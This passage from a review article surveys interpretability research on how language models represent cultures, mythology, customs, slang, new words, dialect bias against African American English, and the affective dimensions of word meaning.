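2. The researchers record the vectors for the instruction's tokens after each layer. They leave out the question's own tokens, so that the country's name isn't there to be copied.
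3. They insert these vectors into a second language model, the decoder, which they have trained to answer questions about another model's vectors. Each layer has its own version of the decoder.
4. They ask the decoder "What is the assistant thinking about?" Another language model then labels each reply according to whether it mentions the topic, a culture or an answer.

One question was about snacks in South Korean shopping malls. For the first few layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder produced irrelevant sentences about infinity and time. Its output mentioned the cultural significance of a snack at layer 8, described snacks in Japan from layers 10 to 14, and switched to Korea at layer 18. At layer 22 it named *hotteok*, a filled pancake, which was also Llama's answer.

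This order was typical. Across the questions, the topic tended to appear first, then the right culture, then the answer. The topic appeared at a similar depth for every country, but the right culture did not. The table gives results for Llama, which has 32 layers. The last column comes from a second test, in which the researchers asked the decoder directly which culture the model was thinking about:

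| Country in the question | Average layer where it first appears | Correct identifications, averaged over layers |
|---|---|---|
| China | 12.8 | 51% |
| United States | 13.2 | 38% |
| Spain | 13.9 | 53% |
| South Korea | 15.5 | 50% |
| Ethiopia | 17.9 | 44% |
| Azerbaijan | 18.4 | 22% |
| Algeria | 21.9 | 7% |

Before the decoder reached the right country, it often gave a wider region or a neighbour, such as North Africa or Morocco for Algeria. Its most common wrong answer, regardless of the question, was Japan for Llama and the United States for Gemma.

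The decoder is a language model, so it may fill in a familiar culture when the vectors are vague. Yu and colleagues tested whether it was inventing its replies. From layer 6 onwards, its account of the model's reasoning resembled the explanation the model later wrote, and the resemblance was weaker when they gave the decoder random vectors or vectors from science questions. This shows that the decoder uses the vectors, though some of the details it adds may not come from them. They also didn't alter the vectors, so they haven't shown that the model gets answers about a country wrong because it settles on that country late.

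### Gods that models recognise but do not name

Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, locate the problem at the output. They took 27 roles from a standard index of folk literature, such as the supreme sky god, and listed who fills each role in ten traditions, including the Greek, Finnish, Ukrainian, Egyptian and Chinese. They then gave 18 open models three tests:

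- The model read a sentence such as "Zeus embodies the role of the supreme sky god", and a probe predicted the tradition from the vectors for the name. At the best layer it was right 79 per cent of the time on average. A classifier that saw only the spelling of the names scored 60 per cent.
- The model picked, for example, the Finnish sky god from a list of ten sky gods, one per tradition. It was right 67 per cent of the time.
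- The model named the god without a list. It was right 26 per cent of the time.

In every model, the most common result was that the probe identified the tradition but the model gave a wrong name. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that models represent the differences between cultures but lose those differences when turning vectors into words.

But the probe's task is easier than the model's, because the probe is given the name. Someone who can't recall the Slavic god of thunder may still recognise "Perun" as Slavic. The list of ten also supplies the names, so a failure of recall explains the drop from 67 to 26 per cent at least as well as a failure at the output does. To show that the knowledge was present but unexpressed, a researcher would have to ask for the Slavic god and find "Perun" in the model's vectors before supplying the name.

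In another experiment, copying vectors from a prompt about one tradition into a prompt about another changed the model's preferred name most often when done in the last quarter of the layers. But by that stage a vector contains most of what determines the next word, so copying it would have a large effect wherever the original problem arose.

When models gave wrong names, there was little sign that they generally substituted Greek gods. When a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1 per cent of the time, which suggests incomplete knowledge more than a fixed substitute. Substitution was clearer when models chose from a list of names. In 49 per cent of errors about Roman gods, the model chose the Greek counterpart, compared with about 11 per cent expected by chance.

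The language of the question also affected how accurately models named gods. Their accuracy was 24 percentage points higher in English than in modern Greek for Greek gods, and 18 points higher in English than in Arabic for Egyptian gods. Accuracy for Chinese and Finnish gods was 7 and 6 points higher in Chinese and Finnish than in English, but rewording the question alone produced differences of about 4 points. When a correct answer in either language counted, the score was 8 points higher than in the better language alone. A model that fails to name a god in one language may therefore still be able to do so in another.

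The findings of CulTrace and the mythology study are compatible. CulTrace examines how a model identifies which culture a question is about, while the mythology study tests whether the model then produces the right name. Chelombitko and colleagues, discussing earlier work by Yu and colleagues, accept that both problems can occur in the same model. The first may contribute to the second, because if Llama identifies Algeria only at about layer 22, it has few layers left to retrieve an Algerian dish. Researchers could test this by copying the later vectors for Algeria into an earlier layer and checking whether the answers improve.

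### Customs that models know but abandon

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, tested more directly whether a model lacks knowledge of a custom or has it and doesn't use it. They built 9,261 everyday scenarios from published profiles of 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the model advises the host what to do with it. According to the profile of Indonesia, the host should put it aside to open later. Some prompts named the country, some also stated the true custom, and some stated a false one, in this case that people open gifts immediately. Two other language models judged how often the advice followed the documented custom:

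| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country | 44% | 40% | 52% |
| Country | 58% | 63% | 75% |
| Country and true custom | 93% | 93% | 96% |
| Country and false custom | 18% | 16% | 43% |

When the prompt named no country, the advice suited five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than it suited the others. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 7 and 9 points.

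The models' vectors show the same default. Arif and colleagues measured how far naming a country moved the vector for the last token of the prompt. In all three models, naming the United States moved the vector least of the 75 countries, which suggests that the models already defaulted to something close to an American context. Country names that moved the vector further also tended to improve the advice more, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. But every prompt was in English, and someone who writes in English without mentioning a country may well be American, so the default is partly a reasonable guess.

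CulTrace found a different default, Japan, in the same Llama model. This may be because people writing in English often describe Japanese customs as a culture but seldom describe their own that way. A model could then follow American customs without representing them as American. This would also explain why the decoder identified the United States less often than Spain or China.

The three models also arrange the countries in similar ways, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.86 between their tables of distances. These distances correlated less strongly, at 0.28 to 0.52, with differences in values from the World Values Survey, which covers 43 of the countries. Arif and colleagues suggest that the models agree because they learned from similar descriptions of the countries. This pattern favours the inheritance view over the view that the models converge on what the countries are actually like, although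 one survey is an imperfect measure of a culture.

The researchers tested whether stating a false custom erased a model's information about the real one. In Llama and Gemma, they blocked attention from the answer to the tokens that stated the false custom. In scenarios that the model had answered correctly from the country's name alone, this raised the share of correct advice from 26 to 89 per cent in Llama and from 18 to 86 per cent in Gemma. The models still contained the correct information, but the false statement had overridden it.

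With the false custom blocked, Llama gave correct advice in just 14 per cent of the scenarios it had got wrong from the country's name, and Gemma in 26 per cent. Missing knowledge may explain some of these failures, but not necessarily all. In 17 to 27 per cent of all scenarios with only the country named, a model chose the right behaviour from two options but didn't recommend it in its own words. Some of these choices were lucky guesses, since there were only two options.

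Qwen's advice depended heavily on how the prompt presented a false custom. It was correct 5 per cent of the time when the prompt attributed the custom to a guide, 48 per cent when the prompt gave no source, and 91 per cent when the user expressed doubt. Accepting the custom isn't always a mistake, because a user may intend it as a premise. In a small sample of answers that followed a false custom, Qwen usually treated it as something the prompt had specified, while Llama usually presented it as a fact about the country.

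Teaching the models more about each country improved their advice when the prompt gave only the country's name, but made them follow false customs stated in the prompt even more often. When Arif and colleagues added training examples that corrected false customs, correct advice in such cases rose to between 85 and 93 per cent, including for countries left out of the training. However, the models then gave slightly worse advice when the stated custom was true.

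### Predicting an answer and controlling it

Arif and colleagues could often predict whether a model would resist a false custom before the model wrote anything. Given one case where the model resisted and one where it didn't, a probe ranked the two correctly 79 per cent of the time in Llama, 84 per cent in Gemma and 92 per cent in Qwen. A single sparse autoencoder feature did nearly as well in Qwen, at 83 to 87 per cent.

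That feature had little effect on whether Qwen's advice was correct. Holding it at a high value while Qwen wrote raised the rate of correct advice only from 46.2 to 49.5 per cent, and tripling the value added nothing. Switching the feature off did not change the rate. The interventions still changed the wording of at least 83 per cent of the answers. The feature seems to reflect a decision that depends on many directions.

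Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, had more success by combining many features. They ran statements about 22 countries through three models and selected the features that best indicated which country a statement described. Some were easy to interpret, such as one for olives that was active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. To steer a model towards Thailand, they subtracted the other countries' average feature values from Thailand's, converted the difference into a direction, and added it to the model's vectors.

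Without steering or a country in the prompt, 33 per cent of Gemma-2-9B's creative writing was closest to the profile of the United States and 27 per cent to that of the United Kingdom. In the main comparison, two language models judged whether steering or a prompt that began "I am from" followed by the country's name produced text that better reflected the target culture. Steering won 48 per cent of the time, lost 24 per cent and tied the rest. It also won 53 per cent and lost 17 per cent on how uncommon the cultural details were. Combining steering with the country's name worked better still.

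The results varied by country. Steering towards Thailand won 19 of 25 comparisons and lost 3, but steering towards Egypt won 5 and lost 11, and Israel's result was similar. The results for Egypt and Israel improved when the prompt also named the country. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that the steering direction contained relevant knowledge but didn't identify the culture clearly enough by itself.

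The success suggests that models have cultural knowledge that an ordinary prompt does not bring out. But no Thai or Egyptian readers judged the texts, and a language model may give high scores to a text just because it contains many recognisable details. The researchers also chose the steering strength for each country partly by whether it beat the prompt on the judges' scores, which biases the comparison in favour of steering.

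The two studies are compatible. Arif and colleagues changed one feature and needed the model to reject a statement in the prompt, while Khanuja and colleagues changed many features across all layers and needed only a story with more Thai content. Adding details that a prompt leaves open is probably easier than overturning what it states. Steering can also affect values. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a direction moved three models across the map of cultural values, and that reversing it moved them the other way. The effect stopped growing beyond a certain steering strength.

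Features linked to a culture may also contain stereotypes. *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs* (Simbeck and Mahran, 2025) compared the features activated by simple sentences about five religions with those activated by words such as "terrorist". In all five models, Islam shared the most features with the violent words. In Gemma-2-2B it shared 45, compared with 36 or 37 for each of the other religions. The differences are small, and since every religion shared so many features with these words, much of the overlap probably comes from the similar form of the sentences.

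### English as an intermediary

Asking in another language would help little if the model converted the question into English internally. *LinguaMap* (2026) summarises several studies that found signs of this, including a 2024 study of Llama-2 by Wendler and colleagues. Wendler's team used the logit lens, which treats a vector from a middle layer as if it came from the last layer and uses it to score possible next words. Even when neither the prompt nor the answer was in English, the middle layers often favoured an English word.

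Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, describe two explanations for why English is favoured inside multilingual models. The model may translate a question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. Alternatively, its middle layers may represent concepts shared by many languages, which lie closest to English words because English dominates the training text. In a version of Llama adapted to Chinese, the favoured language was Chinese.

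Part of the apparent reliance on English comes from the choice of probe. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied several probes to the same vectors. The logit lens gave English a large share, while a probe that compared each vector with typical vectors for each language gave English much less and the language of the prompt more. English was also stronger in Llama-2 than in Aya-23, and weakest in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. Post-training made little difference. Nobody has an independent record of which language a model works in, so Bayazit and colleagues can't say which probe is right.

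Martins and Dunn found that information about the original language persists throughout Llama 3.2 1B. They gave it 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament in Portuguese, Spanish and French. In the first, middle and last layers, 98 or 99 per cent of the sentences were closer to the average vector for their own language than to the other two averages. This suggests that the model does not discard the original language, but it could still share concepts across languages, because one vector can contain both a concept and a language. When a sentence was correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana", the model placed it closer to Spanish, the larger language, from the fourth layer on.

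Cultural knowledge may also be partly separate for each language. In *Language over Content*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal features that led Gemma 2 2B to its answers to 50 cultural questions, then scored how much the features overlapped between questions, from 0 to 1. In American English, questions about South Korea and the United States had an overlap of 0.37. The same questions about South Korea, asked in Korean and in English, had an overlap of only 0.01. Different alphabets guarantee some of this difference, because the model has to read and write different tokens. But the result fits the mythology study, in which models could name some gods in one language and not in another.

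*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that in R1-Qwen-32B, vectors for languages with a lot of training text are closer to the English vectors than those for languages with little. If the model uses English as an intermediate step, this may therefore affect some languages more than others.

If a model translated every question into English, it would lose distinctions that English doesn't make, but GPT-4 gives the two Russian blues separate names, so at least some survive. If languages instead share concepts inside the model, as their similar arrangements of colours suggest, associations from English text could spread to other languages through those concepts. A shared representation of "wedding" might include white dresses and speeches, and the model could then describe an American wedding in fluent Hindi.

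None of these studies tests whether English-like processing causes a model to favor American customs. Researchers could give Arif and colleagues' scenarios to Llama-2 and Apertus in Hindi, without naming a country. If Llama-2's advice suited American customs more often than Apertus's did, the cause could be English-like processing or the difference in the models' training text. A stronger test would steer one model's middle layers away from English and check whether its advice became less American.

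## How models handle slang and words that change meaning

Groups within a country, such as fans, friends and generations, also have their own slang, which they use partly to show who belongs. Language models have trouble keeping up with slang because a new term can become common within months, while a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once training ends.

Slang also reuses old words, sometimes with the opposite meaning. "Chronic" describes a long-lasting illness in standard English, but as slang it can mean "excellent" or refer to strong cannabis. Other meanings are familiar only to one group. *From Utterances to Networks* (Wang, Underwood and Sun, 2026) studies 54 Reddit communities whose moderators keep glossaries of local slang. Among fans of George R. R. Martin's fantasy novels, "ASOS" means *A Storm of Swords*, while most British shoppers would take it for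 a clothes retailer.

### One slang word inside a model

As slang, "salty" means annoyed or resentful. It is probably a single token in most models, like most English slang words. In *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), a study of slang in English, Hebrew and Russian, 968 uses of English slang contained 977 tokens. The Hebrew and Russian words averaged almost two tokens each, so a model has to combine tokens to get their meanings.

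The model then looks up the embedding for the token "salty", which is the same whether the sentence is about soup or a sore loser. This vector reflects every use of the word in the training text. If 80 per cent of those uses concern food and 20 per cent concern annoyance, the words found near "salty" are a mixture of the words found near each sense, in the same proportions. If the food sense alone had the vector (1, 0) and the annoyed sense (0, 1), averaging over all uses would put "salty" at (0.8, 0.2), with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the food sense and 0.24 to the annoyed sense.

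A word's embedding is roughly an average of its uses in the training text, so a rare sense usually has little influence on it, and a sense that arose after training has none. Even if most teenagers now use "salty" to mean annoyed, the training text also contains decades of recipes that use it to describe taste.

*Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers* (2024) describes how the layers can correct for this by using the context, which makes the vectors for different senses diverge. According to *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that Llama-2 distinguished word senses best around layers 6 to 8 of its 32. Like the colour ring, this information was clearest well before the output.

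Most chatbots process text from left to right, so a word's vector can draw only on what came before it. In "salty about losing", the clue to the slang meaning, "losing", comes after "salty", so the model has to combine the two at a later token.

There is little evidence about how models represent slang internally. *A Universal Vibe?* used a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features to look for features active on slang but not on literal uses of words. It found no single "slang neuron". When one of the more selective features was active, the token was slang 85 per cent of the time, but the feature missed many slang tokens. Broader features were active on more than 85 per cent of the slang tokens, but also on many literal ones. Slang made up 41 per cent of the tokens in the data, so a feature active on every token would have caught all the slang, and 41 per cent of its activations would have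 been on slang. The broad features may therefore reveal little about slang.

These features could also reflect the informal tone of the sentence rather than the word's meaning, and Liu and colleagues' result concerns ambiguous words in general. To learn how a model settles on a slang sense, researchers could record the vector for "salty" after every layer in sentences about food and about annoyance. They could then shift the vector from one sense towards the other and check whether the model's paraphrase of the sentence changes.

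### Measuring a change of meaning

Most research on changing meanings uses models to study language. Researchers train separate word embeddings on text from successive periods and compare a word's vectors across those periods. Wong (2026), in *Language, Place, and Social Media*, did this with New Zealand communities on Reddit, where the meaning of "chippy" changed from a potato chip to the nickname of a former prime minister.

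Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first component of a vector measures association with food and the second association with politics:

- In 2016, "chippy" is (5, 0).
- In 2020, it is (4, 3).
- In 2023, it is (0, 5).

All three vectors have length 5. The cosine similarity between 2016 and 2020 is 20/25, or 0.8. Between 2020 and 2023 it is 15/25, or 0.6, and between 2016 and 2023 it is 0. The meaning therefore changed faster in the second interval, and by 2023 it had no measured similarity to the 2016 meaning.

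Word vectors from different periods can't be compared directly if they were trained separately, because they have no common axes. Researchers can rotate one period's vectors to match another's as closely as possible, or start each period's training from the previous period's vectors. The results are still uneven. Wong tested 13 words whose meanings Reddit users had discussed, and only three shifted as expected. One of the clearer cases was "snapper", whose meaning shifted from a transport card back to a fish.

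Cosine similarity can easily miss a new sense of a word when most uses still have the old one. If "salty" had once referred only to food, its vector in the earlier example would have moved from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.2) as the annoyed sense grew to a fifth of all uses. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.97, which looks like almost no change.

In *Slangvolution*, Keidar, Opedal and colleagues (2022) used a language model to produce a vector for each use of a word, rather than one vector per word. They took tweets from 2010 and 2020, each containing at least one of 100 slang words and 100 standard words. They measured a word's change in meaning by the average distance between its 2010 and 2020 vectors, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Among the words with enough tweets, slang words averaged 0.56 and standard words 0.65, so the slang words had changed less in meaning.

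Their popularity changed more. After an adjustment for Twitter's growth, people used the average slang word about 38 per cent less in 2020 than in 2010, and the average standard word about 70 per cent more. "Duckface", a pouting expression for photographs, kept its meaning but went out of fashion. Much of the turnover in slang may therefore come from words appearing and disappearing.

This conclusion does not cover words with both slang and standard senses, such as "tool", "salty" and "chronic", because Keidar and colleagues left them out of their main analysis. The gap matters because these words are the most likely to mislead a model.

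The score is also imperfect, since it implausibly ranked "anticlockwise" as the word that had changed most. A word with two stable senses can also score high, because many of the pairs compare one sense with the other. The standard words had more dictionary senses on average (3.1 against 2.1), which could explain part of their higher scores, although Keidar and colleagues, based on their statistical analysis, attributed the difference to slang itself.

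### Words with slang and standard senses

*The BD-LSC Dataset* (Aloraini and Batista-Navarro, 2026) covers words that *Slangvolution* left out, those with both slang and standard senses. Annotators recorded which senses of 79 such words appeared in 1980–1999, 2000–2009 and 2010–2020. A word could gain one sense and lose another over the same interval, but in earlier tests such a word counted only as "changed". For ten of the words, including "salty", "chronic" and "germ", the annotators also labelled the sense of every use, more than 12,000 in all.

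OpenAI's GPT-4o, prompted with a few examples, was the most consistent system. It identified the right sense in 77 to 83 per cent of uses, depending on the period. When every sense counted equally, however rare, it scored only 0.49 to 0.54 out of 1, and no system exceeded 0.66. The high accuracy came mainly from common standard senses. For example, in a sentence about a "germ" who ruins every party, GPT-4o chose the microorganism sense instead of the insult.

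GPT-4o also took "salty" literally in a tweet about someone who had snapped at a friend in a group chat. BERT and a much simpler program that counted words and letter sequences both got it right. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. The errors are still what one would expect if a model falls back on a word's most common sense when the context is weak.

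The benchmark probably exaggerates how many senses are new. Its data for the first two periods comes from books, magazines and newspapers, while its data for the third comes from Twitter. A slang sense that people had used in conversation for years could first appear in the data in 2010 just because the source had changed.

### Slang invented by people and by models

Recognising slang is different from producing it. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (Wu and Sun, 2025) compared 9,115 entries from the Online Slang Dictionary, which records slang that people use, with 58,197 generated by GPT-4o and the small model Llama-3-8B. Each entry had a term, a definition and an example sentence. Some prompts gave the model a definition from the dictionary, while others let it choose the meaning.

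The dictionary had a fairly even balance between new words and new uses of old ones, but both models strongly favoured new words. GPT-4o's new words had an average of 2.4 to 2.6 meaningful parts, compared with 2.0 for people's and 1.7 for Llama-3's.

The human definitions were also more often about sex, money and swearing, while GPT-4o's were full of words such as "energy", "excitement", "playful" and "laughter". Wu and Sun suggest that post-training steered the models away from offensive subjects, which is plausible, although they didn't test base models.

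When the models reused an existing word, they usually moved its meaning further than people do. Wu and Sun measured the distance between the slang definition and the average of the word's standard definitions. This distance averaged 1.23 for GPT-4o and 1.14 for people, but the human distances varied almost twice as much, from small extensions of an existing meaning to large departures from it. The models came closer to people in how surprising a reused word was in its example sentence.

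Part of the difference comes from the task. Wu and Sun asked the models for novel slang, which encourages made-up words, while a dictionary mostly contains slang that enough people adopted for someone to record it. It would be fairer to compare the models' slang with slang that people invent on the spot. The models' tendency toward cheerful subjects is harder to explain this way, since a request for new slang doesn't rule out sex or money.

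GPT-4o was much better at understanding existing slang. Given four options, it chose the right definition for 99 per cent of the dictionary's terms and 91 per cent of slang from film subtitles. Its training data may have included the dictionary, which would help explain the higher figure. Models showed a similar gap with abstract nouns. They could rate the nouns much as people do, but described them with different associations.

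A model can also learn patterns of slang from another model. Training Llama-3 on GPT-4o's coinages raised the average number of parts in Llama-3's new words from 1.7 to about 2.0, while training it on human coinages raised the average only to 1.8. As more text on the web comes from models, what later models learn about slang may partly reflect the output of earlier ones.

### Words newer than the training text

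A model may never have seen a new word, or may have seen it only a few times. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *KoNeoBench*, tested nine models on 1,785 Korean words that first appeared in online news between 2020 and 2024. One is *hokangseu*, a blend of "hotel" and the French word *vacances*, which means a holiday at a hotel near home. The table gives the main results, with and without a sentence that used the word:

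| Task | GPT-5.4 | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the word missing from a sentence | 66% | 47% |
| Recover the words behind a blend or abbreviation (score out of 100) | 50 | 27 |
| Assign the word to one of 16 subject categories | 53% | 37% |
| The same, with an example sentence | 63% | 51% |
| Define the word (score out of 10) | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| The same, with an example sentence | 8.7 | 7.2 |

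In the first task, most wrong answers were other new words with related meanings or forms. The models could usually identify roughly what kind of word belonged in the sentence, but not the exact word. Linguistics students did better than GPT-5.4 on the first two tasks, but GPT-5.4 was better at identifying the specialised fields that technical terms came from.

Without an example sentence, the models' definitions were worse for newer words. Training cut-offs explain part of this, but most of the models came out after many of the words did, so Lee and colleagues also attribute it to rarity. A word that appeared in 2023 may be in the training text of a 2026 model but occur too rarely for the model to learn it well. Korean adds difficulty by attaching grammatical endings to nouns, and the models did slightly worse when the missing word included one.

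Giving the models an example sentence improved their definitions and reduced the decline for newer words. It helped less with Solar-10.7B, an older Korean model, whose score rose only from 3.5 to 4.4. A model needs enough skill in the language to work out a word's meaning from context. The examples may have been unusually helpful because they came from news articles, where journalists often explain new words, which people seldom do in group chats.

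A definition can help even more. In the Reddit study, Wang and colleagues gave small models a comment, a slang term and its definition from the community's glossary, and asked whether the comment used the term in that sense. The best model, Google's Gemma-4-E4B, scored 93 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed slang and false alarms. It scored 84 when it had to search a whole glossary for the terms in a comment, a drop Wang and colleagues attribute mainly to the longer prompt. The task is easier than defining a word, since the model only has to check a meaning someone has already written down.

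These results suggest that web search could fill much of the gap, as Lee and colleagues propose, but neither study tested it. In both, the researchers supplied the right information, which a search engine would have to find. That is easy for a word that newspapers have explained and harder for one that a single community uses. A search might also return a more common meaning, such as the clothes retailer for "ASOS". Some words may not trigger a search at all. An invented word such as *hokangseu* looks unfamiliar, but "salty" looks like an ordinary word with a familiar meaning. KoNeoBench can't be used to measure how often models fail to search for words like "salty", because it leaves out old words with new meanings.

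Another approach is to train separate models on text from different periods. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained six small models on text collected in successive two-year periods from 2013 to 2024. For a question about a given year, they combined only the models trained on text from that year or earlier. This reduced errors about facts tied to particular dates, but the combined system did somewhat worse on general tests than one model trained on everything. The study tested facts, not slang, but researchers could use the same models to check how much text must use a word in a new sense before the word's vector changes. However, the dates record when software collected each page, so even the latest period includes old writing.

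### Prejudice about dialects

People judge speakers by how they talk, and models can learn these judgements along with the words. Most of the research concerns African American English, which more than 30 million people speak. The dialect has its own consistent grammatical rules, such as the habitual "be" in "he be working", but many people wrongly hear it as slang or bad English.

In 2024 Hofmann and colleagues adapted a method that linguists use to study prejudice against dialects, in which listeners judge the same message in two dialects. They gave models tweets in African American English and in standard American English and asked what the writer was like. The models associated African American English with traits such as "lazy" and "dirty", and the prejudice also affected their judgements about jobs and crimes. The models gave flattering answers when a prompt mentioned race, and *Dialect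 vs Demographics* (2026) notes that this contrast was especially sharp in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Neither increasing model size nor training on human feedback removed the prejudice.

Later tests found dialect bias in newer models. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version written by crowd workers. GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, and scored the African American English versions as less intelligent, less polite and more aggressive. The difference grew when a model was given both versions at once, as it might be when ranking job applicants. The crowd workers may have toned the tweets down as they rewrote them, which could explain some of the difference in politeness. It would not explain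 why the difference grew when the same tweets were compared side by side.

Naming the dialect in the prompt also increased the bias. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' finding, but Hofmann's team mentioned race rather than dialect. Developers have trained models to speak respectfully about racial groups and may have paid much less attention to how models describe a dialect. Kondapally and colleagues then trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This reduced the bias on some traits when the model rated tweets separately, but did not reliably do so when it compared them side by side.

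Models have little chance to learn the dialect well from their training text. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that the dialect makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of the documents in major collections. The systems that score answers during post-training also tend to give it lower scores.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) has the most direct evidence from inside models. It tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on 17,479 tweets and their standard English translations by Google's Gemini. For all six models, the standard continuation was more predictable than the original, even after an opening in African American English. Of the four classes of dialect features compared, clause-level constructions, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody", were associated with the strongest preference for standard English. Part of this preference may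 be unrelated to dialect, because a language model wrote the standard versions, and such text tends to be more predictable than a tweet.

The researchers then looked for the dialect in the models' vectors:

1. They subtracted the vector for the standard version of each opening from the vector for the original, and averaged the differences over 7,000 pairs. This gave a dialect direction for each layer.
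2. They added noise to the embeddings of the dialect words, then restored the original vectors one layer at a time. They selected the four layers where this did most to bring back a preference for the dialect.
3. They added the dialect direction to the vectors in those layers while the model ran.

Before steering, the models chose the matching continuation after an opening in African American English 30 to 44 per cent of the time. Steering raised this to between 50 and 66 per cent and had little effect on their choices after standard English. It also made the models more consistent when they labelled the two versions of a tweet as positive, negative or neutral. Three native speakers compared continuations without knowing which model had been steered. They judged the steered model's continuation a better match for the dialect 73 per cent of the time, and the original model's 10 per cent of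 the time.

The models therefore represent the dialect in a form that affects what they write. The experiment doesn't show where they store the association with laziness or low intelligence, because the researchers didn't repeat the trait ratings under steering. Steering every conversation towards the dialect would not be a good remedy. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that Black users are hurt when software corrects their English, but also want to decide when a model writes in African American English.

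## What drives the behaviour, and which stage of training puts it there

Steering models towards African American English changed what they wrote, but holding a cultural feature at a high value in Qwen barely changed its advice. A human-like structure inside a model may therefore affect its behaviour or have little to do with it. When the structure does affect behaviour, it could have come from either pretraining or post-training.

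### Three dimensions of word meaning

In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales such as warm–cold and ugly–beautiful. Ratings on different scales were closely related. For example, people tend to rate soft things as kind. Three dimensions captured much of the variation: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Researchers later found the same three in many countries, so they may be common to all human cultures.

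Kozlowski and colleagues looked for these dimensions in the embedding matrices of three Gemma 3 models. They already had scores for 301 words on 28 antonym scales. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scales along which the words differ most, then the next strongest combination, and so on. If the scales were unrelated, each component would account for 1/28 of the variation, or 3.6 per cent, and three would account for 11 per cent. In the models, the first three accounted for 40 to 55 per cent. The table shows words from the two ends of each component:

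| Component | People's ratings | Gemma models |
|---|---|---|
| First | Evaluation: "peace" against "thief" | Evaluation: good against bad |
| Second | Potency: "sword" and "army" against "lazy" and "soft" | Vibrancy: "spicy" and "fiery" against "plain" and "slow" |
| Third | Activity: "tornado" and "puppies" against "chair" and "box" | Activity: "rapid" and "danger" against "calm" and "slow" |

The difference in the second row can't come from the choice of words or scales, because the survey covered the same ones. It could come from the antonyms that represented each scale, or from the way people write.

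The relationships between the scales were also similar in people's ratings and the model's scores. Kozlowski and colleagues correlated every pair of scales, once using the ratings and once using the scores. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the two sets of correlations agreed at 0.82, and at 0.73 when the researchers scored the model's whole vocabulary instead of the 301 words. The convergence view has difficulty explaining this, since softness and kindness have little in common apart from how people feel about them. The inheritance view explains it easily, and so does the co-occurrence view if people use both words in similar passages.

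### How a more beautiful "winter" becomes kinder

The experiment with "winter" shows that the models use this structure, which the match with people's ratings doesn't establish. Shifting "winter" towards "beautiful" also moved the model's answer towards kindness. Kozlowski and colleagues took the direction from ugly to beautiful, scaled it to 35 per cent of the length of the vector for "winter" and added it to that vector. They shrank the result back to the original length. They gave the model a sentence about whether winter is more "kind" or "cruel", cut off just before the answer, and compared the probabilities of the two words. They repeated this with ten pairs of antonyms for each scale, in both orders.

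A little arithmetic predicts the side effect. Suppose that the vector for "winter" and the directions for beauty and kindness all have length 1. Adding 0.35 times the beauty direction changes the word's score for kindness by

0.35 × cos(beauty, kindness)

If the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.3, the score rises by about 0.1. If a third direction, such as foolish–wise, is at right angles to beauty, the score on that scale stays the same. (Restoring the original length changes these figures slightly.)

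All three models' answers followed this pattern. For the most closely aligned pairs, the side effect averaged about 10 percentage points in the smallest model and was weaker in the two larger ones.

The edit may make a model respond much as it would to the phrase "beautiful winter", but the model still links beauty to kindness, as people do. That link probably came from people. The experiment doesn't show which texts gave the word its position. It also doesn't show whether post-training moved the word, because all three models were post-trained.

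Some researchers try to prevent side effects by reducing the overlap between directions. One method, called whitening, rescales the space so that words vary equally in every direction. When Kozlowski and colleagues tried it, the average correlation with people's ratings fell by about 20 per cent.

The correlation falls because people's ratings of different traits overlap. Someone who rates "thief" as cruel is drawing partly on a general sense that thieves are bad. Words vary widely along the good–bad direction, and whitening shrinks such directions the most. The new kindness score therefore depends less on general goodness than people's ratings do. A developer who wants to change one association must either accept changes to related ones or use directions that match human meanings less well.

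### Pleasantness and intensity

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant) and their arousal (how intense). In 1980 James Russell arranged emotions in a circle on these two dimensions. The emotion words in Singh and Chopra's map spread out along the same two dimensions.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, looked for the circle in models from the Llama and Qwen families and then used it for steering. They found the two directions in three steps:

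1. They took short texts that people had labelled with one of 27 emotions, and averaged the model's last-token vectors for each emotion. From each average they subtracted the average for neutral texts.
2. They asked the model to rate the name of each emotion for valence and arousal, from −1 to 1.
3. They fitted a formula that predicts these ratings from the main components of the emotion vectors. Its weights define one direction for valence and another for arousal.

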